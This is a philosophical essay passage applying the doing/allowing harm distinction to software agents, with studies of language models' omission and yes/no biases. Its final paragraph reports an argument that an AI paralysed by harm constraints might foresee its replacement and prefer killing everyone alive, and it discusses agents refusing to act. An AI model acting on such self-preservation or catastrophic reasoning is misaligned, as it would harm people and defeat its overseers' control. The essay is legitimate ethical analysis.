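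Critics have attacked this part of the account with cases in which something bad has become normal. Woollard describes a woman, tired of car thieves, who removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief steals the car, cannot stop, and dies. On Woollard's account, she does harm because people presuppose that cars have brake cables. Blair imagines a neighbourhood where owners often remove the cables and the thieves know it. The missing cable then contradicts no presupposition, so the woman seems merely to allow the death, though she has done the same thing. He also imagines a long war in which bombs regularly suck the oxygen out of the air. A similar case in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is set on Mars, where Paul is trapped in a cave with a pocket of air that only Peter knows about. Peter plainly kills Paul by pumping the air out, even though nobody expects to find oxygen on Mars.

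Woollard can answer several of these cases without presuppositions. Her endnote counts an unclaimed natural resource as the victim's if he is obviously using it, which covers the air that Paul and the people under the bombs were breathing. Blair adds the case of a man stabbed in the heart, who dies because no blood reaches his brain. This is also a negative fact, and it surprises nobody where stabbings are common, but the blood belongs to the victim. The same answer preserves the verdict on Valve, since some gases, such as carbon monoxide, poison people by keeping oxygen from their tissues. The brake cable may fall under the amendment about guns, because the woman's car kills the thief.

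Omissions are harder to classify, because often nothing belonging to the victim is missing. Suppose one building agent has reported every gas leak for a year, so the staff no longer think about gas. In the building next door, another agent has missed every second leak, and nobody there expects it to warn them. Today both agents detect a leak and send no warning. On Woollard's account, the reliable agent does harm and the unreliable one merely allows it, so an agent that failed often enough could be judged less harshly for the same omission.

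In its first week, an agent has no record for people to rely on. The staff may expect warnings because the last system gave them, while a visiting contractor expects nothing and the vendor advertises "complete building care". It is unclear whose presuppositions count, or how many people must share one before it is normal. So for a new kind of agent, what people normally presuppose is often unsettled, and more investigation will not settle it.

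A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that two of Woollard's cases belong together. The absent actor causes disappointment because an audience came expecting to see him. Graeme ruins his teeth by not brushing them, and nobody's expectations play any part in the decay. If we keep only cases like the actor's, an investigator can ask a better question, namely whether the worker acted on his expectation of a warning. If he went to the boiler room because no warning had come, as under the staff rule that silence means a room is safe, the agent did harm. If he was already inside, or would have gone in regardless, the agent merely allowed it. This test departs from Woollard's account, but it doesn't require anyone to decide what is normal.

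Expectations can also be unfair. The same review imagines a town where everyone is expected to go to church on Sundays. Staying at home might count as doing harm if harm resulted, and a constraint against it would impose on people who never wanted to go. In the office building, the burden would fall on the operator. Suppose the operator bought an agent to schedule the heating, and the agent happened to report two leaks in its first month. If the staff now rely on the agent for warnings, treating its silence as doing harm would commit the operator to a service it never offered. A notice that the system does not monitor gas would prevent this, provided the staff read it before the leak.

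### Starting from the worker's rights

An investigator could ask only what the worker was entitled to, instead of what the agent owns. Draper takes this approach in *Rights and the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2005). According to Liu's *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Draper bases positive rights on the value of well-being, and negative rights on well-being together with autonomy. Rights to aid typically leave other people fewer alternatives than rights against interference do, as in Bennett's comparison of commands to act and commands to refrain. For Draper, rights to aid therefore restrict people's autonomy more, which is why they are usually weaker. Draper does not think the resulting distinction matches ordinary talk of doing and allowing, and would abandon the doctrine and ask about rights directly.

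Liu objects that a right to aid also protects people. Having to throw a life preserver restricts you, but you benefit if someone has to throw one to you, and Draper needs to explain why the benefit does not make up for the restriction. Liu thinks that interfering with someone is an evil in addition to any loss. A neuroscientist who points a mind-control device at you wrongs you even if the device does not work. By this reasoning, switching off the worker's own alarm is objectionable even if no gas ever leaks. But Liu also holds that only an intentional action can interfere unjustly, so applying this view to a tool call requires deciding whether the agent acts intentionally.

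Draper's explanation has an odd result for software. A right to a warning closes off the agent's alternatives, but it is doubtful that a software agent has any autonomy worth protecting. If it has none, then apart from any burden the warning places on the operator, little remains of the usual reason for treating the worker's right to a warning as weaker than his right not to be gassed.

Kamm's view depends less on property than Woollard's does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that letting someone die has two essential features. The victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and the alternative is for someone to interfere with the agent. Suppose the same test applies to injuries. If the agent has been reading the gas sensor every minute and stops, the worker loses only safety that the agent was then providing. If the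 agent switches off an alarm that runs by itself, the worker loses safety that did not depend on the agent's current efforts, even if the agent installed the alarm on Monday. Kamm's test therefore gives a clear answer here, whereas McMahan's rule left open whether a silent alarm was operative.

Kamm's other property, interference with the agent, is harder to find in a machine. Having to stop and help interferes with a rescuer who had other plans. If nothing counts as interfering with a software agent, then it cannot let anyone die in Kamm's sense, even by sending nothing. An investigator could look for interference with the operator's plans instead, but in Silence the operator would almost certainly have wanted the warning sent.

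## How consistently people and language models sort the cases

A person or another language model usually applies these accounts to an agent's log, and both can make errors that don't come from the account itself. People's views about whether conduct was wrong affect whether they call it doing or allowing harm. A model's answer can depend on whether the question is worded so that the same judgment requires a "yes" or a "no".

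Some of the relevant experiments ask people to classify conduct as doing or allowing harm. Others ask people or models to choose between acting and not acting, or to say how much they approve of a choice. Psychologists use the term omission bias for a preference for harms caused by omissions over equal or smaller harms caused by acts. Whether a rater has this preference does not establish how accurately they classify cases.

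### Disapproval and the word "doing"

Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, found in two experiments that people are more likely to describe behaviour as actively doing something, rather than passively allowing it, when the behaviour is morally bad.

This is a problem for anyone judging Silence, because most readers will condemn the agent and may therefore say it did harm. The finding also lends some support to Rickless, who thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement when the enemy takes the net. But it doesn't show he is right about the net, because a judgement can be correct even if malice influenced it.

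Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect when they asked medical professionals and laypeople about doctors' actions at the end of a patient's life. Participants tended to say that the doctor allowed the patient's life to end if the patient wanted to die, but that the doctor ended it if the patient wanted to live. This happened whether the doctor withheld treatment or gave a lethal injection. McMahan's respirator cases differ similarly, since the doctor has official sanction and the enemy does not, so some of the contrast people see between those cases may come from what they think the remover was entitled to do.

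One explanation is that moral views affect which alternatives people think about. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* proposes this as a common explanation for several effects of moral views on other judgements, including those about causation, freedom and intention. It would make the spring-loaded gas valve especially hard to judge, because the verdict there depended on whether the investigator imagined the model producing nothing or continuing to send its signals. An investigator who thinks the model ought to have kept signalling may find the second comparison obvious and conclude that the model did harm, without noticing that another comparison was possible.

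Whether people classify conduct as doing or allowing harm also affects how they judge it morally. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between action and omission affects moral judgement mainly through people's views about what caused the harm. So a rater may condemn the agent, classify its conduct as doing harm because of that, and then treat the classification as another reason to condemn it.

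However, people do not always conflate classifying an act with judging whether it is wrong. In a behavioural study by Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, the agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, but the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they classified it as a killing. The researchers concluded that people were not basing their moral judgements on the classifications. This is encouraging for having raters classify first and evaluate later, but it raises doubts about the classifications themselves, since whether the boiler room warms up before or after the gas reaches the worker is irrelevant under all of the philosophical accounts.

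A defender of ordinary usage could say that these effects are not mistakes. Colombo's thesis argues that the distinction captures a particular way of being causally relevant to an outcome, but that people apply it using both empirical and normative expectations. On this view, some moral considerations belong in the classification, and there may not always be a fact about where the line falls. That might be how people use the words. But if the classification is supposed to help raters decide how hard the agent's conduct is to justify, it can't do so when they have already used the justification to classify the conduct.

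### Offering people a third answer

Disagreement about Alarm may arise partly because raters have only two categories. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, report three studies that support treating enabling as a category of its own. They used versions of Bennett's cases, changed so that the injury was the same in each. They considered a case in which John removes a rock from the path of a rolling cart, and another, called Interpose, in which Tom is about to get out of the cart's way and John puts down a rock that stops him. In both cases, John interferes with something that would have kept Tom safe.

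The first two studies concerned classification, and Barry and colleagues take the results as evidence that people see cases like these as neither doing nor allowing. In the third, participants judged who should pay compensation. They treated enabling more like doing harm when the agent was culpable and more like allowing harm when the agent was innocent. So even if a third label, "enabling", keeps culpability out of the classification, culpability still affects judgments about compensation. Two raters might agree that the agent in Alarm enabled the poisoning but disagree about compensation because one blames the agent more.

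The label "enabled" is also ambiguous. Barry and colleagues describe experiments by Phillip Wolff in which people watched simulations of a boat and a bank of fans in a shallow pool. Wolff's theory predicts that people will say the fans "caused" the boat to reach a cone if it had no tendency to go there, and "enabled" it to if it was already heading that way and the fans pushed it along. People's answers fitted the theory. But fans that push a boat are helping it, which is different from removing a rock from its path. A rater could take "enabled" to mean either, so the rating form needs to define the word.

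### Losses and missed gains

A more general doubt is that the distinction between doing and allowing harm may reflect how people describe outcomes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), participants considered a hypothetical disease threatening 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of that group preferred the certain option, although both groups had the same options, described differently.

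The philosopher Tamara Horowitz argued that a similar habit could explain intuitions about doing and allowing. Killing will seem worse than failing to rescue if people see killing as imposing a loss, see failing to rescue as withholding a gain, and care more about losses. Frances Kamm replied that the distinction between losses and missed gains does not match the one between doing and allowing. Someone who gets no help may lose a life he already has, and someone can harm a person by blocking a gain he was about to receive.

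The four cases support Kamm's view. The worker starts healthy and ends up poisoned in both Valve and Silence, so he suffers a loss each time. But once the leak has started in Silence, a rater might think of him as already doomed and see a warning as a gain he failed to receive. The disease experiment is therefore not a good reason to reject the distinction, but it is a reason to describe the worker's situation in the same words in every case.

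Ratings can also depend on whether people see the choices together or separately. In two studies in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, participants rated decisions to knowingly harm a resource to limit a greater harm, or to let the greater harm happen. When participants saw both choices together, the total harm influenced their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing did not. When they saw only a decision to do harm, their approval depended on how far they endorsed moral rules and on their style of thinking. Participants who saw both choices may still have seen a difference between them, since the ratings measured approval.

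### Models that prefer inaction

Most research on language models concerns what they would do or advise in a dilemma. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with moral rules, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than the participants did. A second study, with 474 participants, replicated this result and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A third, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models again showed both tendencies, but the participants did not.

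404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of the second tendency. In the example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model answers no when asked whether you would leave the call to help, and also answers no when asked whether you would stay on the call instead of helping.

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into something like a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning probably caused both tendencies. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current models.

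In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used more dilemmas, each with two wordings. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the action wording, a friend who can kill it humanely is waiting for you to decide, and the question is whether you will have the friend do it. In the omission wording, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop the friend. A model whose answers consistently favor killing the deer should say yes to the first question and no to the second, and one whose answers favor leaving it alive should do the reverse. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

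They tested eight models on 218 such pairs. When the models could not reason before answering, they said no to both wordings in 30% of pairs on average. The rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Gemini also said yes to both most often, in 22.7% of pairs, so it was not the most consistent. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, said no to both in 6% to 25.2% of pairs.

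These rates overstate how often the problem would arise in general. Lee and colleagues asked a model to answer 657 pairs from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only the pairs on which at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On a random sample of all the pairs, the eight models averaged about 17%.

They also tried four changes to the instructions. The table gives averages for the eight models.

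| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome favoured in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only yes or no | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

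Asking for a tentative answer first worsened the results, perhaps because the models then produced arguments for that answer. Thinking step by step reduced double noes in all eight models, but part of the reduction came from more double yeses. Stating a principle first helped six models and hurt two. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of double noes rose from 49.1% to 89.6%, so an instruction that helps on average can make a particular model worse.

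None of this measures whether models can tell doing from allowing. A person who accepts the doctrine could say no to both wordings of the deer question on principle, because she may think it wrong to have the deer killed but see no duty to stop a friend from killing it. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either action or inaction is morally better, but their word "bias" could suggest that anyone who answers this way has made a mistake.

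Lee and colleagues' labels would also make a poor answer key for sorting cases into doing and allowing harm. In another of their dilemmas, you owe a relative money and have scheduled a bank transfer that will go through tomorrow unless you cancel it. They label letting it go through as inaction and cancelling it as action. But you started the transfer, so on Foot's account you do any harm it causes, as with the scheduled purge of the gas line. Cancelling it only allows harm, as in Woollard's case of the cancelled direct debit.

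Two other studies compare more and less active choices, but neither tests whether people or models classify them as doing or allowing harm. *CORDA* (2026) found that models more readily followed a specified moral ranking when doing so meant causing harm with a lever than when it required a more direct harmful act. On Woollard's version of Foot's account, both are cases of doing harm, because a person who uses a lever to send a tram towards someone does harm, as Jones does when he pushes the rock into Victim's branch of the tunnel. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models' and people's preferences about what a machine should do in driving dilemmas. One of the nine preferences it measured was between staying on course and swerving.

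### Yes, no and the order of the options

If an organisation asks a language model whether an agent did harm, the form of the question matters more directly than the model's tendency to favour inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree and found that they tend to answer "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral answers.

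Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several biases that a yes-or-no question mixes together. A model may favour the word "no", the option listed first, or the verdict that affirms what the question proposes. Huang varied these factors independently across twenty moral dilemmas, running about 1.35 million trials on ten more recent models in 23 configurations, and measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1.

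With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall shift, −0.91, when the question changed from approving to opposing a course of action. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had an overall shift of only −0.08 and looked almost unbiased. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model still favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Asking each question both ways would therefore have revealed the bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not in GPT-5.6-Luna. Reasoning reduced many of these effects but did not reliably remove them.

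Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model sort the answers. Two families of sorting models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned the same one to opposite sides. The sorted answers also matched the models' ratings of the same choices fairly closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. This suggests that a good part of the instability comes from the answer format, which a rater can change. However, the models were deciding what to do, so free-text classifications of doing and allowing may not be as stable.

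### Training a model on the doctrine

Another approach would be to train a model on the doctrine. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They wrote four short constitutions, or lists of principles, and used each to train a small model, Mistral 7B. Article VI of the deontological constitution gives more moral weight to doing harm than to allowing it. It adds that omitting, enabling, redirecting and accelerating help to settle when moral constraints apply, but it defines none of these terms, so a rater could not use it to classify Alarm.

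The small model learned from the article only indirectly. A larger model read the small model's answers to harmful requests, criticised them in light of the constitution and rewrote them. Del Pinal and colleagues then trained the small model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In a published example about ruining a colleague's reputation, the criticisms mention prohibitions, duties and treating people merely as means, but not doing and allowing. Article VI would matter little for most requests of this kind, since someone who asks for help with a smear campaign is plainly asking for help in doing harm.

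Training on a broad range of requests cut the share of harmful responses from 92.1% to 6.3% on a test of 240 requests. The consequentialist constitution, which has no such article, cut it to 7.8%, not significantly different from 6.3%. The deontological training also lowered the model's agreement with utilitarian statements from 61% to 16%. Its agreement with deontological statements stayed at 63%, though it explicitly rejected fewer of them. Training only on requests about harassment raised that agreement to 96%, and training only on requests about illegal acts raised it to 94%. These figures measure safe behaviour and professed beliefs. A model could agree that people have duties regardless of the consequences and still misclassify the agent in Silence.

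### Checks for a rater

The simplest check is to reword the question. Suppose an investigator runs a model 100 times on each of two questions about Alarm: "Did the agent do harm to the worker?" and "Did the agent merely allow harm to the worker?" The model says yes to the first 30 times and yes to the second 20 times. If we treat the answers as exclusive, the share of "doing" verdicts is p₊ = 0.3 on the first wording and p₋ = 0.8 on the second. Adapting Huang's measures, we get

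leaning towards "doing" = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋ = −0.5.

The model shows little preference between the two verdicts but a strong tendency to answer "no". Asking only whether the agent did the harm would therefore have led an investigator to report that it allowed the harm, while asking only whether it allowed the harm would have led to the opposite report. Since a balanced pair of questions can still hide a bias towards the affirmative verdict, asking for a classification in free text and having someone else sort the answers is better. Free text also lets a rater say that the agent enabled the harm, or that the case lacks a fact the account needs.

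The case description also needs rewording. An investigator can replace the function name `silence_alarm` with a neutral code and state what the command did to the siren. The rewording must keep the facts that the philosophical account uses, such as who installed the alarm and whether it would have kept working without the agent. If changing only the name changes the verdict, the rater was responding to the name.

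The case descriptions at this stage should also leave out the agent's motives, its prediction of the poisoning, and any remark about how easily it could have sent a warning. As a test, an investigator could tell some raters that the agent switched off the alarm to keep the heating on schedule, and others that it did so to make an emergency announcement audible. The classification should be the same on most of the accounts. Quinn's extended test is an exception, so raters who apply it need to know the agent's reason for letting a process run, but they don't need an opinion of how bad the reason was.

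Classification should then come before evaluation, preferably with different people doing each. The first rater answers the factual questions an account depends on, such as whether the worker read the reply before he opened the door, and derives the verdict from the answers. The second rater learns the motives and decides how hard the conduct is to justify. If two people classify the same case differently, the investigator can compare their answers to see whether they disagree about whether the worker had read the reply, which more evidence could settle, or about what counts as part of a sequence, which it could not.

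## Deciding what a verdict means when the agent is a machine

Classifying an agent's output as doing or allowing harm matters only if the reasons for treating the two differently still hold when the agent is a machine. Woollard sorts defences of the doctrine by whether they rest on something about the victim or something about the agent. Foot's and Quinn's appeals to rights are victim-centred. Samuel Scheffler's defence is agent-centred, because he argues that people need the distinction to understand themselves as agents subject to norms. Woollard's own defence is mixed, because it appeals to protecting both victims and agents from imposition.

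A machine might lack everything that an agent-centred defence of the doctrine relies on and still poison a human worker. If the doctrine rested only on facts about the agent, a program's doing harm might be no harder to justify than its allowing harm, and an operator could weaken the constraint against doing harm by giving the job to software. That would be a strange result for the worker, who would breathe the same gas whether a person or a program released it.

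### Protection for the person harmed

The worker's body belongs to him whether a person or a program opens the valve, so the victim's side of the mixed defence seems to still apply. But Woollard points out that rain and lightning can also damage what belongs to us without infringing anyone's rights. We therefore need a reason to think a machine is more like a person than like the weather in this respect.

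Woollard's reason comes from two cases. In one, a trolley is carrying a passenger to hospital, and someone is stuck on the track ahead. If the driver stops, the passenger will die of their injuries. If the driver carries on, the trolley will kill the person on the track. The other, which Woollard adapts from Frances Kamm, replaces the trolley with a driverless car on a road too narrow for it to swerve. Woollard thinks both vehicles must stop.

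One person dies whatever the car does, so a rule of minimising deaths would not require it to stop. The simplest explanation is that carrying on would do harm to the pedestrian, whereas stopping would merely allow the passenger to die.

Antti Kauppinen's work suggests another explanation. According to Woollard, he thinks people who use driverless cars are responsible for creating a risk, so the cars should shift danger from bystanders to users. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but doubts that it is all that matters. A case in the office building can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a patient upstairs will die unless a generator starts, and the agent can start it only by opening the valve that will poison the worker. The patient has put nobody at risk, yet it still seems the agent must leave the valve shut.

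### Whether there is an agent at all

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017), whose work Woollard discusses, imagine a scale from intentional human acts to natural disasters such as earthquakes, and place autonomous machines nearer the earthquakes. In their view, an agent must act intentionally, meaning for a reason. This requires beliefs, desires or similar attitudes, and those require conscious experience, which they think machines will lack for at least the near future. If they are right, we can call the results of a machine's behaviour good or bad but can't praise or blame the machine. They conclude that the best world would be one in which machines maximised good outcomes, though they don't think it immediately follows that we should build them.

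Some philosophers attribute beliefs and goals to companies because of how companies function. Christian List (2021) applies the same standard to machines. He argues that driverless cars have beliefs and desires by this standard, and that engineers could feasibly design them to make moral judgements and bear responsibility for what they do. He doesn't claim that they are conscious.

The main question is whether belief requires experience. The building agent writes that the gas will poison the worker, then opens the valve. This text is fairly good evidence of a belief if a belief is whatever plays the right role in guiding behaviour, but if belief requires experience, even sensible text shows very little.

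Woollard argues that we can apply the constraint on doing harm to machines without settling this. Suppose a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve. If the car hits the pedestrian, the driver has done harm, despite not moving and not wanting the collision. This also counts against Quinn's explanation of the passenger on the train, which required the passenger to want the train to keep going. We treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. Woollard suggests that this may be partly a convention, so familiar that we no longer notice it.

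People could adopt a similar convention for driverless machines. They might count a particular human as doing whatever the machine does, or treat the machine as if it were an agent. Woollard thinks the constraint really does apply once such a practice exists. A convention couldn't sensibly cover everything, since a right against a rain cloud would be meaningless, but a constraint on driverless cars would make sense.

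For software, the operator is the obvious person to hold answerable. Sven Nyholm, whom Woollard also discusses, suggests that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, it acts under their supervision, and we can hold them responsible as we do people at the top of a hierarchy. This fits an operator who approves each command better than one who could in theory stop the agent but never reads its log. In cases like the second, there may be no correct answer until people agree on one. Woollard concludes that we may be negotiating new distinctions for machines as well as finding out how the old ones apply.

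However, a convention about who is answerable for the output would not settle how to classify it. Even if the operator counts as doing whatever the agent does, we still need to know whether the agent in Alarm did the harm or allowed it.

### Does a machine need permission to allow harm?

The other half of the doctrine permits people to let some harms happen. Geoff Keeling (2020) describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A driverless car can either brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to intervene would be too demanding.

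Woollard asks who would bear the demand to save others if the car is empty. A human driver can object to having to use their own body to save others. That objection doesn't apply to an empty car, which doesn't own its body as a person does. On List's view, which Woollard finds plausible, machines could have rights only where this served the interests of beings who matter in themselves. It's unclear whose interests an empty car's right to stand by would serve.

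A duty to intervene would not necessarily burden the programmers more either. They have to decide how the car will respond anyway, and programming it to accelerate need not be more work than programming it to brake. The duty might be too demanding if intervening exposed the owner to prosecution, or if the necessary programming made the car behave badly in other situations. If those problems were solved, Woollard thinks regulators could reasonably require empty cars to minimise traffic deaths as a condition of using the roads.

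The argument shows only that if the car may brake, this is probably for the motorcyclist's sake and not the car's. It doesn't show that the car should hit the motorcyclist. Woollard deliberately leaves open whether killing him would be permissible, and the constraint that protects the pedestrian in the hospital case may protect the motorcyclist too.

Suppose a driverless car could save the pedestrians by blocking the motorcycle's path, but this would endanger the car's passenger. That seems too much to ask of the passenger, even though the car would be acting and the passenger would do nothing. Woollard therefore thinks the passenger is protected by a constraint against harming them in this way, rather than by the permission to allow harm that a driver would have.

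The agent in Silence has no body to risk and no passengers, so the verdict that it merely allowed the poisoning does very little to justify its silence. An operator who designed the agent to ignore leaks can't defend the design by saying that bystanders are often permitted not to help.

Operators have interests of their own, and could reasonably object to a duty to evacuate the building at every doubtful reading, or to make the agent search for every danger its sensors might reveal. Neither objection applies to sending one message about a leak the agent has already detected.

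The distinction between doing and allowing harm still matters when the agent can help one person only by harming another. Suppose the agent could save a worker in a gas-filled boiler room only by venting the gas into an office where someone else is sitting. The worker's need doesn't remove the other person's protection against being harmed. For a machine, then, the doctrine limits how it may help people but gives it much less of an excuse for not helping.

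### Programming a machine to do what a person may not

A designer chooses how an agent will behave long before anyone knows who could be harmed. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that this can make a moral difference. They reject what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which says that you may program a machine to act in a certain way in a situation if and only if an impartial human being would be permitted to act that way there. In their view, programming a machine is more like acquiring a disposition than performing an act.

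One of their arguments is about deterrence. Suppose a police force programs robots to respond to any kidnapping with overwhelming force, which would kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If everyone knows this, there will probably be no kidnappings. Programming the robots this way may then be permissible, although a human operator would be wrong to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping. This argument doesn't apply to the boiler room, since a gas leak can't be deterred.

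Their other argument could apply more widely. A medical robot is treating three unconscious patients, who have blood types A, B and AB. All three have a disease that will soon reach one of three equally likely stages. Each stage spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. The robot can give a drug to all three patients or to none. If it gives the drug, the patient who would have survived dies and the other two recover.

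Once the doctors know the stage, giving the drug means killing one patient to save two, which most people would think wrong. But suppose they have to program the robot before the disease progresses. Programming it to give the drug reduces each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Francis and Karhu conclude that the doctors may program the robot to do what would be wrong for a person who knew the stage.

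An obvious objection is that the doctors already know that giving the drug will be wrong at whichever stage the disease reaches. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining three separate drugs, one for each patient. Giving the first patient his drug halves his risk and affects nobody else. It is like operating on an unconscious patient when his cancer has a 2/3 chance of killing him and the operation has only a 1/3 chance. The same reasoning applies to the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the shared one.

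They are less convinced by an argument from rarity. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves suggest that designers may sometimes ignore constraints on doing harm because a vehicle will very rarely be in a situation where the constraints matter. Francis and Karhu reply that designers seldom program a single vehicle. If each vehicle has a 0.01% chance of getting into a certain kind of collision, and a company sells 100,000 of them, the probability that none will do so is

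0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0045%.

The company should expect about ten such collisions. The developer of a model that runs in 100,000 buildings is in the same position and can't assume that a rare choice will never arise.

The medical robot is harder to dismiss, but a rule that lowers everyone's risk in advance can still be wrong. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) adapt a case of Kamm's in which a town considers buying an ambulance controlled by AI. The AI will prevent the ambulance from stopping for someone in the road if stopping would lead to the deaths of a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with this ambulance, since anyone could be a patient or a pedestrian, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it. Francis and Karhu mention the case but take no stand on how far their own argument extends. They claim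 only that lowering everyone's risk provides some justification.

Their argument also has trouble if someone can intervene later. It might be right to program the robot to give the drug, and then right to stop it once the stage was known. In response, they suggest restricting the argument to cases where nobody can override the program. They also compare the program to a fair lottery, whose result people may have reason to respect even if they would otherwise have divided the goods differently.

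An operator can usually stop a software agent, so under the first solution the argument would seldom apply. Suppose a designer writes a rule that the agent should open the valve whenever doing so would save more people than it would kill. Judged before anyone knows the rota, the rule might make everyone on staff safer. But when the agent has to choose, it has information about who is in the boiler room, and an engineer at the controls may have it too. If the engineer ought to stop the agent, the designer has little reason to write the rule.

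The designer's conduct can also be classified differently from the machine's. Suppose an operator replaces a night engineer who would have noticed any leak with an agent instructed to ignore leaks. When gas escapes, the agent merely allows the poisoning by staying silent. But the operator removed a barrier by dismissing the engineer, and on several accounts that counts as doing harm.

### Could a ban on doing harm make an agent passive?

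Even if machines should be subject to a constraint on doing harm, a designer cannot simply forbid them to do any, as D'Alessandro (2024) explains in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Almost any act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an agent that had to avoid every such chance could not act at all. If the designer instead permitted acts whose risk fell below a fixed threshold, the agent would have no basis for choosing the less harmful of two acts whose risks were above it.

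A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how bad the harm would be. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that brings you a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, you should clearly reconsider, but the threshold would still permit pressing it. They prefer to weight each possible outcome by its probability and to count harm the agent does as worse than the same harm merely allowed.

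They then argue that this sensible-looking method leads to paralysis. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change who is born by changing which sperm fertilises the egg. Some of the people born because of your trip will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. The same is true of their children, so the unforeseeable effects of the trip soon outnumber the foreseeable ones.

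A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose an act has n unforeseeable effects, each with probability q of harming someone by an amount h, and the same probability of benefiting someone by h. If harm that an agent does counts k times as much as a benefit, where k is greater than 1, the effects add up to

nqh − knqh = −(k − 1)nqh.

If the agent does nothing, it merely allows whatever happens, so harms and benefits count equally and cancel out. As n grows, the penalty for acting outweighs any ordinary benefit of going to the shop, so you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and as a reason to reject the asymmetries that produce it. They suggest escaping it by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

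One might object that, at least on Woollard's account, such a long chain of events must include a link that breaks it, so the driver merely allows the distant harms. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. If you press a button on the box, someone in the front row will die. Pressing the button is clearly doing harm, however complicated the machinery. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity turns doing into allowing. But you know the button will kill that person, whereas you have no idea whom your trip to the supermarket will harm, or whether it will help them instead.

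Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument, which D'Alessandro quotes and endorses, uses this kind of difference. She holds that when behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. In the calculation above, k then falls to 1 and the penalty disappears. The trip to the supermarket makes no identifiable person more likely to suffer, so the driver may go. Opening the gas valve greatly increases the worker's risk, so the constraint applies in full.

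When we apply this principle can change its verdict. Buying the AI ambulance increases nobody's risk, so judging the purchase alone might seem to remove the special objection to what the ambulance does later. But once a pedestrian is in the road, driving on increases that pedestrian's risk, so an agent that applied the principle to each of its outputs would have to stop.

D'Alessandro argues that an advanced AI system paralysed by its principles could be dangerous, because its developers would probably replace it if it refused to act, and it might foresee this. It might also expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to help create enormous numbers of new people, all of whom would suffer some harm. If it aimed to minimise the wrongs it committed over its lifetime, it might prefer killing the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today to helping bring 10²³ people into existence.

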